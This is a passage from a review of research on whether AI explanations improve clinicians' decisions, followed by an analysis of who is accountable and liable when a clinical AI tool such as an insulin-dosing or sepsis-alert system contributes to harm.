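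Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with every estimate in both stages. Clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved. But age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have identified them beforehand. Ten participants are too few to settle the point, and they estimated gestational age by eye, whereas sonographers normally measure the fetus.

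*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined a treatment decision. Eight clinicians at Chinese hospitals chose insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists. The average difference was 1.14 units when the clinicians worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw which factors had raised or lowered it. With the explanation, the clinicians' doses were significantly closer to the specialists' than when they worked alone, but not significantly closer than when they saw only the AI's dose.

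The table puts these results side by side.

| Task | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, sound model | 73.0% correct | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% correct | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain tumour grading | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal age | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Insulin dose | 1.14 units' error | 1.01 | 0.89 |

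Every figure in the last column is slightly better than the one in the column before, so explanations may well have a small benefit that these experiments were too small to detect. The improvement could also come from practice, because everyone in the fetal age and insulin studies saw the explanations last, after already doing the task twice. However, He and colleagues left at least a week between rounds and did not tell the clinicians that the cases were the same.

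Explanations increased clinicians' confidence more reliably than their accuracy. The insulin prescribers rated their confidence at 7.18 out of 10 without the AI, 7.79 with the AI's dose and 8.49 when the dose came with an explanation. Among the more experienced prescribers, confidence rose while accuracy hardly changed. The sonographers also became slightly more confident with explanations, although their trust in the model, if anything, declined. Greater confidence could do harm if accuracy doesn't improve too, because a doctor who is surer of a decision has less reason to ask a colleague or order another test.

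He and colleagues conclude that explanations may sometimes be necessary for a model to be useful, because the dose alone did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy and the explained dose did. That inference is weak because the two results did not differ significantly from each other, which can happen even when only one of them is significant.

### False explanations

He and colleagues also tested whether clinicians would notice an explanation that made no sense. For ten cases, they shuffled the factors and their contributions, so that one factor might carry another's weight, and specialists checked that none of the explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians saw the AI's dose with these false explanations, without knowing that anything was wrong. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors.

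He and colleagues report this result as a single score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. The score would fall if nonsensical explanations led junior doctors to choose worse doses, which would be alarming. But it would also fall if the doctors kept the right dose and felt less sure of it, which would be a sensible reaction to absurd reasons. These possibilities support opposite conclusions about whether explanations are safe, and a combined score on ten cases cannot distinguish between them.

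The explanations that He and colleagues regard as good have a subtler problem. Their method, a relative of Shapley attribution that also gives values to pairs of factors, originally produced some reasons that specialists considered wrong. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and their glucose after lunch had then risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, but a doctor would count it as a reason to raise it. After the team added medical rules to the explanation method, the revised explanation also counted it as a reason to raise the dose. With all the rules in place, the overlap between the specialists' most important factors and the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

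That figure measures how well the explanations match doctors' expectations, not how accurately they describe the model. The rules changed the explanation but not the model that calculates the dose. If the model really had treated rising glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the original explanation would have exposed a dangerous fault and the revised one would have hidden it. Clinicians find plausible reasons easier to accept, so an explanation method that filters out implausible ones may make errors harder to catch.

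### The format of an explanation

Large language models can present the same reasons in many ways. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung lesions with a conversational AI system that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the system's suggestions were wrong. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients, choosing among three possible diseases for each.

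The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but it affected how long the doctors took, how hard they found the work and how much they trusted the system. Decision trees were the least tiring and flowcharts the slowest. Doctors trusted highlighted text most, although the team had predicted they would trust it least. A company that chose a format by surveying its users would pick highlighted text, despite having no evidence that it leads to better diagnoses.

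The system's reliability did affect accuracy slightly. Doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Scores this high left little room for any format to show an advantage, and harder cases might have revealed differences between formats. Chu and colleagues also had no condition without an explanation, so their study compares formats but doesn't test whether giving an explanation is better than giving none.

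### Counting the evidence

Reviews of this research reach different totals. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI.

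Ud Din and colleagues give a more favourable count for medical imaging. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions or diagnostic accuracy, they class 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. But they class the result for the neurosurgeons as positive because the surgeons did better with explained AI than with no AI, although nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. A count made this way shows that explained AI often helps clinicians, but not how much the explanation contributes.

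*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. It reports that in 38 of these, features such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. It also reports that 22 showed that the format mattered, because some formats added to clinicians' mental workload or encouraged over-reliance. Some studies must fall into both groups. The count also mixes explanations with confidence scores, which show how likely the model's output is to be right, according to the model, but give no reasons for it.

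Jackson and colleagues' count is the best guide of the three to the effect of explanations themselves, because it is the only one limited to larger studies and to a comparison of performance. But it covers only 13 studies, which tested different tasks, and it counts small and large effects equally.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than their results with them. In the imaging review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence found that explanations raised it, and 20 of the 22 that asked about clinical usefulness got positive answers. Only six tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues point out that opinions are also a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because ophthalmologists in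 one of the better studies often understood AI outputs less well than they thought.

Much of this research is weak. The median imaging study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk.

### Why some explanations help

Explanations have improved performance in some experiments. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians diagnostic advice with or without marks on the image showing where the problem was. Accuracy was highest when the advice came from AI and included the marks. According to Nicolson and colleagues, only the physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays improved significantly.

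All the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that made the physicians more willing to accept it would raise their scores, whether or not they had judged the reasons well. Differences in how often the advice is wrong probably explain much of the conflict between studies. Jackson and colleagues describe two experiments in which explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice, and three in which explanations worsened performance when the advice was wrong. In two others, explanations of wrong advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

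Expertise matters because a clinician can reject a bad reason only if they can see that it is bad. A radiologist can see that a mark on a healthy rib is misplaced, but a junior doctor may assume that the software has detected something they missed. In He and colleagues' experiment, junior prescribers gained most from the sound explanations and suffered most from the shuffled ones, as one would expect if they had less knowledge to check the explanations against. However, experts do not consistently have an advantage. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

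The type of explanation also seems to matter. Ud Din and colleagues found better results when the software gave clinicians something to compare than when it showed them heat maps. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a later experiment, the same group showed ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. This improved accuracy and brought trust in the software closer to the level it warranted.

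Explanations in medical terms have also had good results. Radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans rated heat maps poorly, mainly because they highlighted the wrong places, and did not detect lesions better with them. For the same task, Hamm and colleagues (2023) used explanations built from features that radiologists already look for, and reported better understanding, trust and scoring. Only seven radiologists took part, though, and nobody has compared the two approaches in a single trial.

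These successes suggest that explanations help more when clinicians have to weigh evidence than when they can glance at a picture and agree. That is plausible, but showing clinicians similar cases can also mislead them. The sonographers also saw comparisons with earlier images, and some found them very confusing or lost interest in the model's opinion. In another small study, similar examples and scores for medical features raised clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

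More detailed explanations can also make clinicians' decisions worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly elaborate explanations of breast cancer predictions, from a simple confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians understood the elaborate explanations less well than the simplest one, diagnosed less accurately with them, and did not trust the system more.

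### Explained alerts and time pressure

Most of these experiments concern images that a specialist can study without interruption, whereas an alert reaches a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about software that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, provided that the explanations were clear and plausible and pointed to something that could be done.

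The interviewers then showed the clinicians two patients whose deterioration the software had correctly predicted, along with reasons for each prediction from two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method's main reason matched the vital sign that had set off the hospital's existing alarm, and none of the other method's reasons did. For the second, both methods included the right sign but ranked it differently. Disagreements like these did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate.

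Rahman and colleagues chose only correct predictions so that participants would not dismiss a good prediction because of a poor explanation. This choice is understandable, but their findings do not extend to false alarms. Most sepsis alerts are false alarms, and a nurse at the bedside doesn't know whether an alert is accurate when it arrives. The explanation has to help at that point, when a misleading reason could send the nurse to check the wrong thing.

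The clinicians also thought that explanations matter most for building trust in a new tool and matter less as staff learn how useful it is. None of the 14 had used AI-based decision support, so this was a prediction. If they are right, hospitals should keep testing how staff respond to errors after the first few months.

Written cases cannot reproduce the conditions in which clinicians receive such alerts. Participants usually have one patient to think about and know that their judgement is being studied. The researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI predictions came from biased models. In practice, a doctor who has seen a tool succeed 200 times in a row may be much less alert to its next mistake, and a nurse who has dismissed 20 false alarms may ignore a real one.

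Time pressure probably makes people rely on AI more. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit worsened clinicians' unaided diagnoses, but those with AI advice relied on it and did as well as colleagues with no limit. This helps when the advice is sound, but a clinician who has no time to form an opinion can't check wrong advice against it. Reading the explanations may take little time. The sonographers spent an average of 19.6 seconds on each image with explanations and 17.2 without. The difference was not significant, but nobody has tested this on a crowded ward.

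Written cases can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. In hospital, a doctor who doubts a prediction of pneumonia can listen to the patient's chest again, order a blood test or ask a colleague. Jabbour's participants had only the information on the screen, and they might have caught some of the errors they accepted if they could have examined the patient.

Few studies have tested explanations in real care, and their results disagree. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heat maps as they read chest X-rays for COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In a study at three centres, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that real-time AI with explanations significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. Neither result shows the effect of the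 explanation alone. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that followed the effects through to patients' health or tracked how clinicians' reliance changed over months of use.

A hospital that already uses an alert could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning wards to receive it with or without explanations. It would need to record how often staff act on true alerts, how often they act on false ones, and how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. Asking staff whether they liked the explanations would be easier, but in experiments so far, the answers have been a poor guide to whether staff made better decisions.

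## Accountability: who must answer when an AI tool contributes to harm

A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction in an experiment harms nobody, but the same mistake on a ward can kill a patient. The family will want to know who is to blame and who will compensate them. Those may be different parties, and neither may be able to stop the mistake from happening again.

In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) found that writers on health AI use "accountability" to mean liability, responsibility, transparency or answerability, and that some engineers measure it as a model's reliability or stability. Those measures leave out answerability, because a very stable model can still harm someone without anyone having to explain why.

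### Blame, answers, governance and compensation

Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient, who does have sepsis, dies. Moral responsibility concerns whether the nurse deserves blame. If the previous six alerts were false and the patient looked well, many people would not blame her. She still has a duty to explain her decision to the family, her employer and the body that licenses her. This duty, called professional answerability, applies even if she did nothing wrong.

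Institutional governance is how a hospital chooses, tests, monitors and corrects its AI tools. It has failed if, for example, nobody noticed that nurses had stopped reading a tool's alerts. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and a hospital may be liable even if no individual deserves blame.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, draws similar distinctions and adds regulatory oversight as a further kind. Agyei also describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, in which hospitals and developers often fail to assign tasks such as validation and monitoring clearly, or to carry them out once assigned. A court may still order a hospital to pay for harm caused by a tool that nobody there is in charge of, but the payment doesn't make the tool safer for the next patient.

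### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could reasonably have known, that it might happen.
2. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither its developer nor its user can adequately control or predict what it does.
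3. The machine cannot be responsible either, since it has no values of its own and cannot feel shame or suffer punishment.
4. Some of the harm it causes is therefore nobody's responsibility.

In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Giubilini (2025) recounts one of Matthias's examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer. It minimizes missed cancers but raises more false alarms. A false alarm can leave a patient with expenses, distress and side effects from needless treatment, and Matthias thinks that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for these harms.

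The example is weaker than the argument, because somebody chose to accept the extra false alarms. The designers could not know which patients would receive them, but they could estimate how many would. Likewise, a hospital that sets a sepsis threshold knowing it will wrongly flag 120 of every 1,000 patients has enough control and knowledge to answer for that policy. An accountability gap is more plausible when a model makes a kind of error that nobody chose or expected.

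Most hospital models also don't change their rules automatically while in use. Epic's sepsis model changes when a hospital retrains it or the company releases a new version, and someone decides to make either change. *AI liability*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that American guidance finalised in August 2025 lets developers of AI devices plan modifications, and the tests for them, in advance. The control condition is therefore easier to meet than Matthias supposed.

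The knowledge condition is harder to meet, since even a model that never changes may fail in ways its developer could not foresee. But a doctor can know enough to be responsible without understanding how the model calculates its output. If she has read that nobody tested a tool on patients with kidney failure and uses it on one anyway, she knows the relevant risk.

### Giubilini's reply

Giubilini asks which kind of responsibility is supposed to be missing. He draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if they are not to blame. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation, because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes none, because nobody has a duty to guard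 against that.

A doctor who relies on an opaque tool is like the driver. She has a professional obligation to protect her patient, and she helped cause the harm by accepting a wrong diagnosis. She therefore has to answer for it, though a good answer, such as that the tool diagnoses this cancer better than she does, may clear her of blame.

Giubilini concludes that AI leaves no gap in responsibility if a doctor's responsibility means having to answer for harm, but may leave one if it means deserving blame. He doesn't try to settle which meaning is right, and he discusses only cases in which a human makes the final decision.

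Benjamin Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini cites, object that the doctor's excuse assumes what it has to prove. A tool may be better than the average doctor and still not good enough to meet the duty of care, for example if the hospital could have paid for a second test. They want those involved, such as developers and clinicians, to take on responsibility for the gap together. Bagave and colleagues also favour joint accountability, partly to prevent scapegoating.

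The objection is good, because a doctor could give the same excuse after every error. Requiring her to explain herself is useful only if the hospital also has to explain why it chose the tool, and if someone can ask her more specific questions, such as whether she knew about the tool's limits. Joint accountability has a similar weakness, because a developer, hospital and doctor who share responsibility for monitoring a tool can each assume that another is doing it.

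### How blame settles on the clinician

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described the opposite danger, in which a human operator with little control takes too much of the blame for an accident, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public criticism focused on the pilots, although the design of the automation had contributed to their confusion.

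Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims, took up the term in a paper that *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) discusses. In Medical Protection's view, patients may accuse clinicians of negligence for rejecting AI advice that turns out to be right, and clinicians are also the obvious people to sue if they follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

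Clinicians attract blame because they acted last and their names are in the patient's record. The developer made its choices years earlier, and its contracts may protect it. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

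A licence can give a doctor the final decision without giving her the time or information to make it well. When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians biased predictions, most did not notice the bias even with a heat map that revealed it. If an unread acne prescription from Nolla's app in Utah causes harm, the clinician named on it will be easy to blame despite having had no chance to prevent the harm.

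A hospital can check whether it is reasonable to blame a clinician by asking how many competent clinicians would have caught the error given the same screen and few minutes. If most would have missed it, disciplining the clinician involved will not protect future patients.

### A wrong insulin dose on the ward

An invented case shows how the developer, the hospital and the clinician can each contribute to one wrong recommendation. A hospital tool monitors patients' glucose and suggests insulin doses, which a doctor must approve. It recommends 8 units for a man with kidney failure, who needs only 4 because his kidneys clear insulin slowly. The doctor approves the dose, the man's glucose falls dangerously low overnight, and he suffers brain damage.

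Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed tracing harm involving an AI system back through human choices. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he distinguishes five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care for the system once it is in use.

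The developer of the insulin tool controlled the objective and the training. It may have rewarded the model for lowering high glucose quickly without penalising dangerous lows enough. It also trained the model on records that included few patients with kidney failure, and mentioned this on page 40 of the manual. The hospital controlled deployment. It had the manual but switched the tool on in every ward, including the kidney ward, without testing it there. It also neglected ongoing care, because nobody at the hospital reviewed cases of low glucose afterwards.

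The doctor controlled only this dose. She knew about the kidney failure, and doctors learn to reduce insulin for such patients, so she bears some responsibility. How much blame she deserves depends on what the tool led her to believe. If the screen listed kidney function among the patient's data, she might reasonably have assumed that the tool had already allowed for it. She would have a much weaker excuse if the screen displayed a warning that the tool was untested in kidney failure.

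The doctor's mistake does not excuse the hospital or the developer, and an inquiry that examined only her actions would leave their faults uncorrected. The hospital could have prevented this injury and similar ones by keeping the tool off one ward. The developer could have prevented them everywhere by blocking recommendations for the kinds of patients on whom it had not tested the tool.

### The same dose from a pump

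Now suppose the same algorithm runs in a closed-loop pump and delivers the 8 units while the man is asleep at home. The error is the same, but different people had a chance to stop it.

| Party | When a doctor approves each dose | When the pump delivers each dose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model and wrote the warnings | Also set the dose limits and alarms |
| Hospital or clinic | Switched the tool on without testing it locally | Judged the patient suitable and set up the pump |
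| Clinician | Approved this dose | Prescribed the pump months earlier |
| Patient | Had no part in the decision | Could have suspended delivery if awake |

The clinician is still accountable for prescribing a pump to a man with kidney failure, but she cannot answer for a dose she never saw. The developer now has most of the control over that dose, so it should also bear most of the responsibility. The maker of LumineticsCore, an autonomous system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, already accepts liability for the system's performance.

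*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) considers three ways to assign liability for autonomous tools. Courts could treat the tool as a product and make its manufacturer pay for defects. They could treat it like a hospital employee and make the hospital pay, which would encourage hospitals to vet their tools but might discourage them from using any. Or legislators could make the AI a legal person, much like a company, with its own insurance. No jurisdiction has fully adopted legal personhood for AI, and Iong rejects it because it could let the people behind the system escape accountability. He would keep clinicians responsible for AI-assisted decisions and make the businesses behind a tool more liable as it becomes more autonomous.

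This is sensible for a pump, which has an identifiable manufacturer and usually a clinic that supervises its use. A therapy chatbot downloaded at home has no hospital or clinician behind it, so only its company can answer for a harmful reply. The company may be tempted to blame the user for ignoring a disclaimer, just as a pump company may blame a patient for sleeping through an alarm. Patients too can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure of the system.

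### Records, reports and redress

Nobody can give a useful answer about the insulin dose unless the hospital can find out what happened. The hospital needs to have arrangements for this in place before anything goes wrong, and most of them work even if the model is a black box.

| Mechanism | What it provides in the insulin case | Does it need an explanation of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Someone with the authority to switch the tool off | No |
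| Version records | Which model and settings were running that night | No |
| Logs | The inputs, the recommended dose and the doctor's response | No |
| Incident reports | News of the injury for the developer and regulator | No |
| Investigation | The reason the patient received 8 units | Sometimes |
| Compensation | Money for the patient's care | Usually not |
| Challenge to a decision | Grounds for disputing it | Usually |

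The owner should be a named person, since a committee that meets every three months cannot promptly stop a dangerous tool. The AMA recommends making an executive accountable as part of a hospital's governance of AI. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts because somebody there had the authority to do so. Hospitals especially needed such owners for Epic's first sepsis model. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) describes that model as subject only to hospital-level governance, because FDA had not cleared it.

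Bagave and colleagues compare one kind of logging to an aircraft's flight recorder, which collects data for accident investigations. Becker's Hospital Review lists version histories, time-stamped audit trails and indicators of uncertainty among the minimum requirements, and recommends that clinicians briefly record why they overrode a tool. Logs should also show what the doctor saw on the screen and for how long. Otherwise an investigator may learn that the doctor clicked "approve" but not that another window hid the warning. Detailed logs reduce privacy for staff as well as patients.

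Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months and to report serious incidents immediately to the provider and the authorities, as Cognizant explains. The EU has postponed these duties. Six months is too short for many disputes, because an injured patient in England generally has three years to sue. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could comply with the rule and still be unable to show what its tool recommended.

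Incident reports matter because a single hospital may never see enough cases to notice a pattern. Suppose the insulin tool seriously harms one in 500 patients with kidney failure, and a typical hospital treats 100 such patients a year. Each hospital would see about one case every five years and might put it down to bad luck. If 200 hospitals reported their cases to the developer, it would receive about 40 a year. The developer could then see that these patients all had kidney failure, even without understanding how the model works.

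An investigator often doesn't need an explanation either. With the right version of the model and the logged inputs, she can rerun it with a different value for kidney function and see whether the dose changes. If it stays at 8 units, kidney function did not affect the dose. A chatbot is harder to test this way because the same message may produce a different reply each time, so the company has to save the original conversation.

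Explanations are more useful when the investigator does not know what to change. For example, the model might have responded to an odd combination of medicines, and a good explanation could narrow the search. Bagave and colleagues therefore regard explainability as one tool for accountability, not a complete solution. An explanation can also make the doctor look more culpable, because it gave her reasons she could have questioned.

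Patients can receive compensation without anyone finding the cause of the harm inside the model. New Zealand's public accident scheme, for example, covers treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove fault. Such a scheme pays patients sooner, but it gives developers little financial reason to fix their tools unless someone also investigates and can order changes. Patients who challenge a decision, however, usually need the reasons for it.

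### Negligence

Becker's Hospital Review cites a survey by WHO's European office in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, reported having standards for who is liable when an AI system in health care makes an error. Elsewhere, courts have to apply older law.

A patient claiming negligence must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the harm. English courts commonly apply the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The test is hard to apply to a new AI tool because doctors may not yet agree on how to use it.

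Iong reports that most legal experts still consider the clinician responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. Accurate tools may also raise the standard of care, so a doctor could be negligent for ignoring one. He notes that doctors may then defer to the software against their own judgement for fear of how a court will later see the case.

According to Phillips, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes legal statements on new technology, values negligence law for its flexibility. A court can consider what each party knew and did, which suits a case like the insulin dose, where several parties made mistakes. But the patient has to prove which party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, and the developer and the hospital hold much of the evidence. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof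 in claims over AI, but later withdrew it.

### Defective software in the European Union

Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older tools will mostly remain under the previous rules. Cognizant points out that companies that build AI into medical devices or apps count as manufacturers.

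The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which could matter for therapy chatbots. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, so an AI tool's opacity can count against its manufacturer. The preamble adds that claimants need not explain how the AI works to benefit from the presumption.

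A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This standard will be hard to apply to a tool that everyone knows is sometimes wrong. Epic's second sepsis model missed more than a third of sepsis cases in Boston, so a family could not prove a defect just by showing that it missed their relative's sepsis. They would have a stronger case if they showed that the model missed far more patients of a certain kind than the company had disclosed.

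Manufacturers remain liable for defects they introduce through updates. However, they can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. EU countries may restrict this defence, but where it applies, the law still leaves something like Matthias's gap, because a patient could be harmed by an undiscoverable defect and receive nothing from the manufacturer. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the developer's control could itself count as the manufacturer, so hospitals should establish who will be the manufacturer of a retrained model before they retrain it.

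### Whether software is a product in England

England still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Medical Protection argues that this leaves a gap, because courts have held that software is not a product under the act. Phillips considers the law not entirely settled and reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review product liability.

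The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 draft statement treats AI inside a physical product, such as a smart fridge, as covered by product liability, and standalone AI as generally outside it. On this view, a patient injured by the algorithm in an insulin pump could sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but a patient injured by a downloaded sepsis model could not. The distinction has little to do with safety, since the same faulty code could cause the same injury in either form. It is also hard to apply to a pump whose algorithm runs on the patient's phone.

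The gap affects doctors employed by NHS hospitals in England less than the phrase "liability sink" suggests, because the NHS normally pays the damages when they are negligent. They may still have to defend their licences, and a hospital that can't recover money from the developer has less to spend on patients.

### American law

American rules vary by state, and courts have treated developers inconsistently. Hilbert told Bettelheim and Owens that courts around the country are holding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does, but the Alabama developer avoided liability through its licence.

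California has put more responsibility on hospitals. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) concludes that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will have to answer for AI used in clinical care. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, one new law requires health facilities to make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. This puts the duty on the facility, which decides how many patients each nurse looks after and how long she has to consider an alert.

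### What mock jurors think of doctors who use AI

American juries decide many malpractice trials, so researchers have tested whether AI changes how ordinary people judge a doctor. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to consider a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed for about half the participants and lung cancer for the rest. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's role varied. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

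| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who overlooked something that the AI had found were blamed much more than those who had worked without AI. When the AI had missed it too, radiologists were blamed slightly less than those who had worked without AI, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

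Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made a large difference in the brain bleed case. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient fell from 73% to 49%. When the AI had missed the bleed, learning that only 1% of the scans it cleared contained one reduced the share from 50% to 34%. The figures had less effect in the cancer case. A nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert could use the same defence, since most such alerts are false. She would need only the tool's error rate, not an explanation of the score.

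In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who received treatment advice from AI. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve participants' judgments of the doctor.

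Medical Protection's concern is therefore justified for doctors who reject AI advice that proves right, but there is less evidence that doctors look worse for following wrong advice than for making the same mistake alone. These experiments are only a rough guide to trials, because the participants read a short description and decided alone, whereas jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Judges, not juries, normally decide clinical negligence cases in England, so the results apply less directly to Medical Protection's British members.

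### The proposals from doctors' organisations

The AMA published a non-binding governance framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Control and knowledge are also Matthias's two conditions, but Matthias looked for one party who fully met both, while the AMA uses them to divide responsibility among several. In the insulin case, the framework would put most of the responsibility on the hospital and developer, and some on the doctor.

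Later that month the AMA published a brief on liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the cost of claims against the vendor. Such clauses can undo the division of responsibility, because a hospital that signs one may end up paying for the developer's mistakes.

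NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November the AMA's delegates asked for more specific legal protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. Bettelheim and Owens report that the AMA also wants to protect physicians when a tool used as intended injures a patient. Vendors would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals or insurers that required staff to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

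Medical Protection also wants legal reform to protect clinicians, but its main complaint is about product law. It contrasts the English position with the EU's extension of product liability to AI. If England did the same, patients would have another party to sue, and clinicians would be less likely to pay for a developer's mistake. Clinicians would still be liable for their own negligence. The AMA would go further and protect physicians directly. Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, since the AMA represents physicians and Medical Protection helps its members with claims against them.

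The juror experiments suggest that the AMA's proposals respond to a real problem. But physicians who are protected whether they follow a tool or reject it have less legal reason to think carefully about that decision. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the AMA, in a separate framework with the Digital Medicine Society, says physicians are still ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect their patients' goals. The two positions are compatible if physicians must explain their decisions to patients and licensing boards even when they do not have to pay damages. A liability shield would then be tolerable only where those boards actually investigate.

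Much would also depend on the words "as intended", because the vendor usually defines the intended use. If that definition requires doctors to verify every recommendation independently, a doctor who trusts the tool on a busy night has not used it as intended and may lose her protection. Legislators could prevent this by requiring vendors to show through testing that ordinary clinicians can do these checks under normal time pressure.

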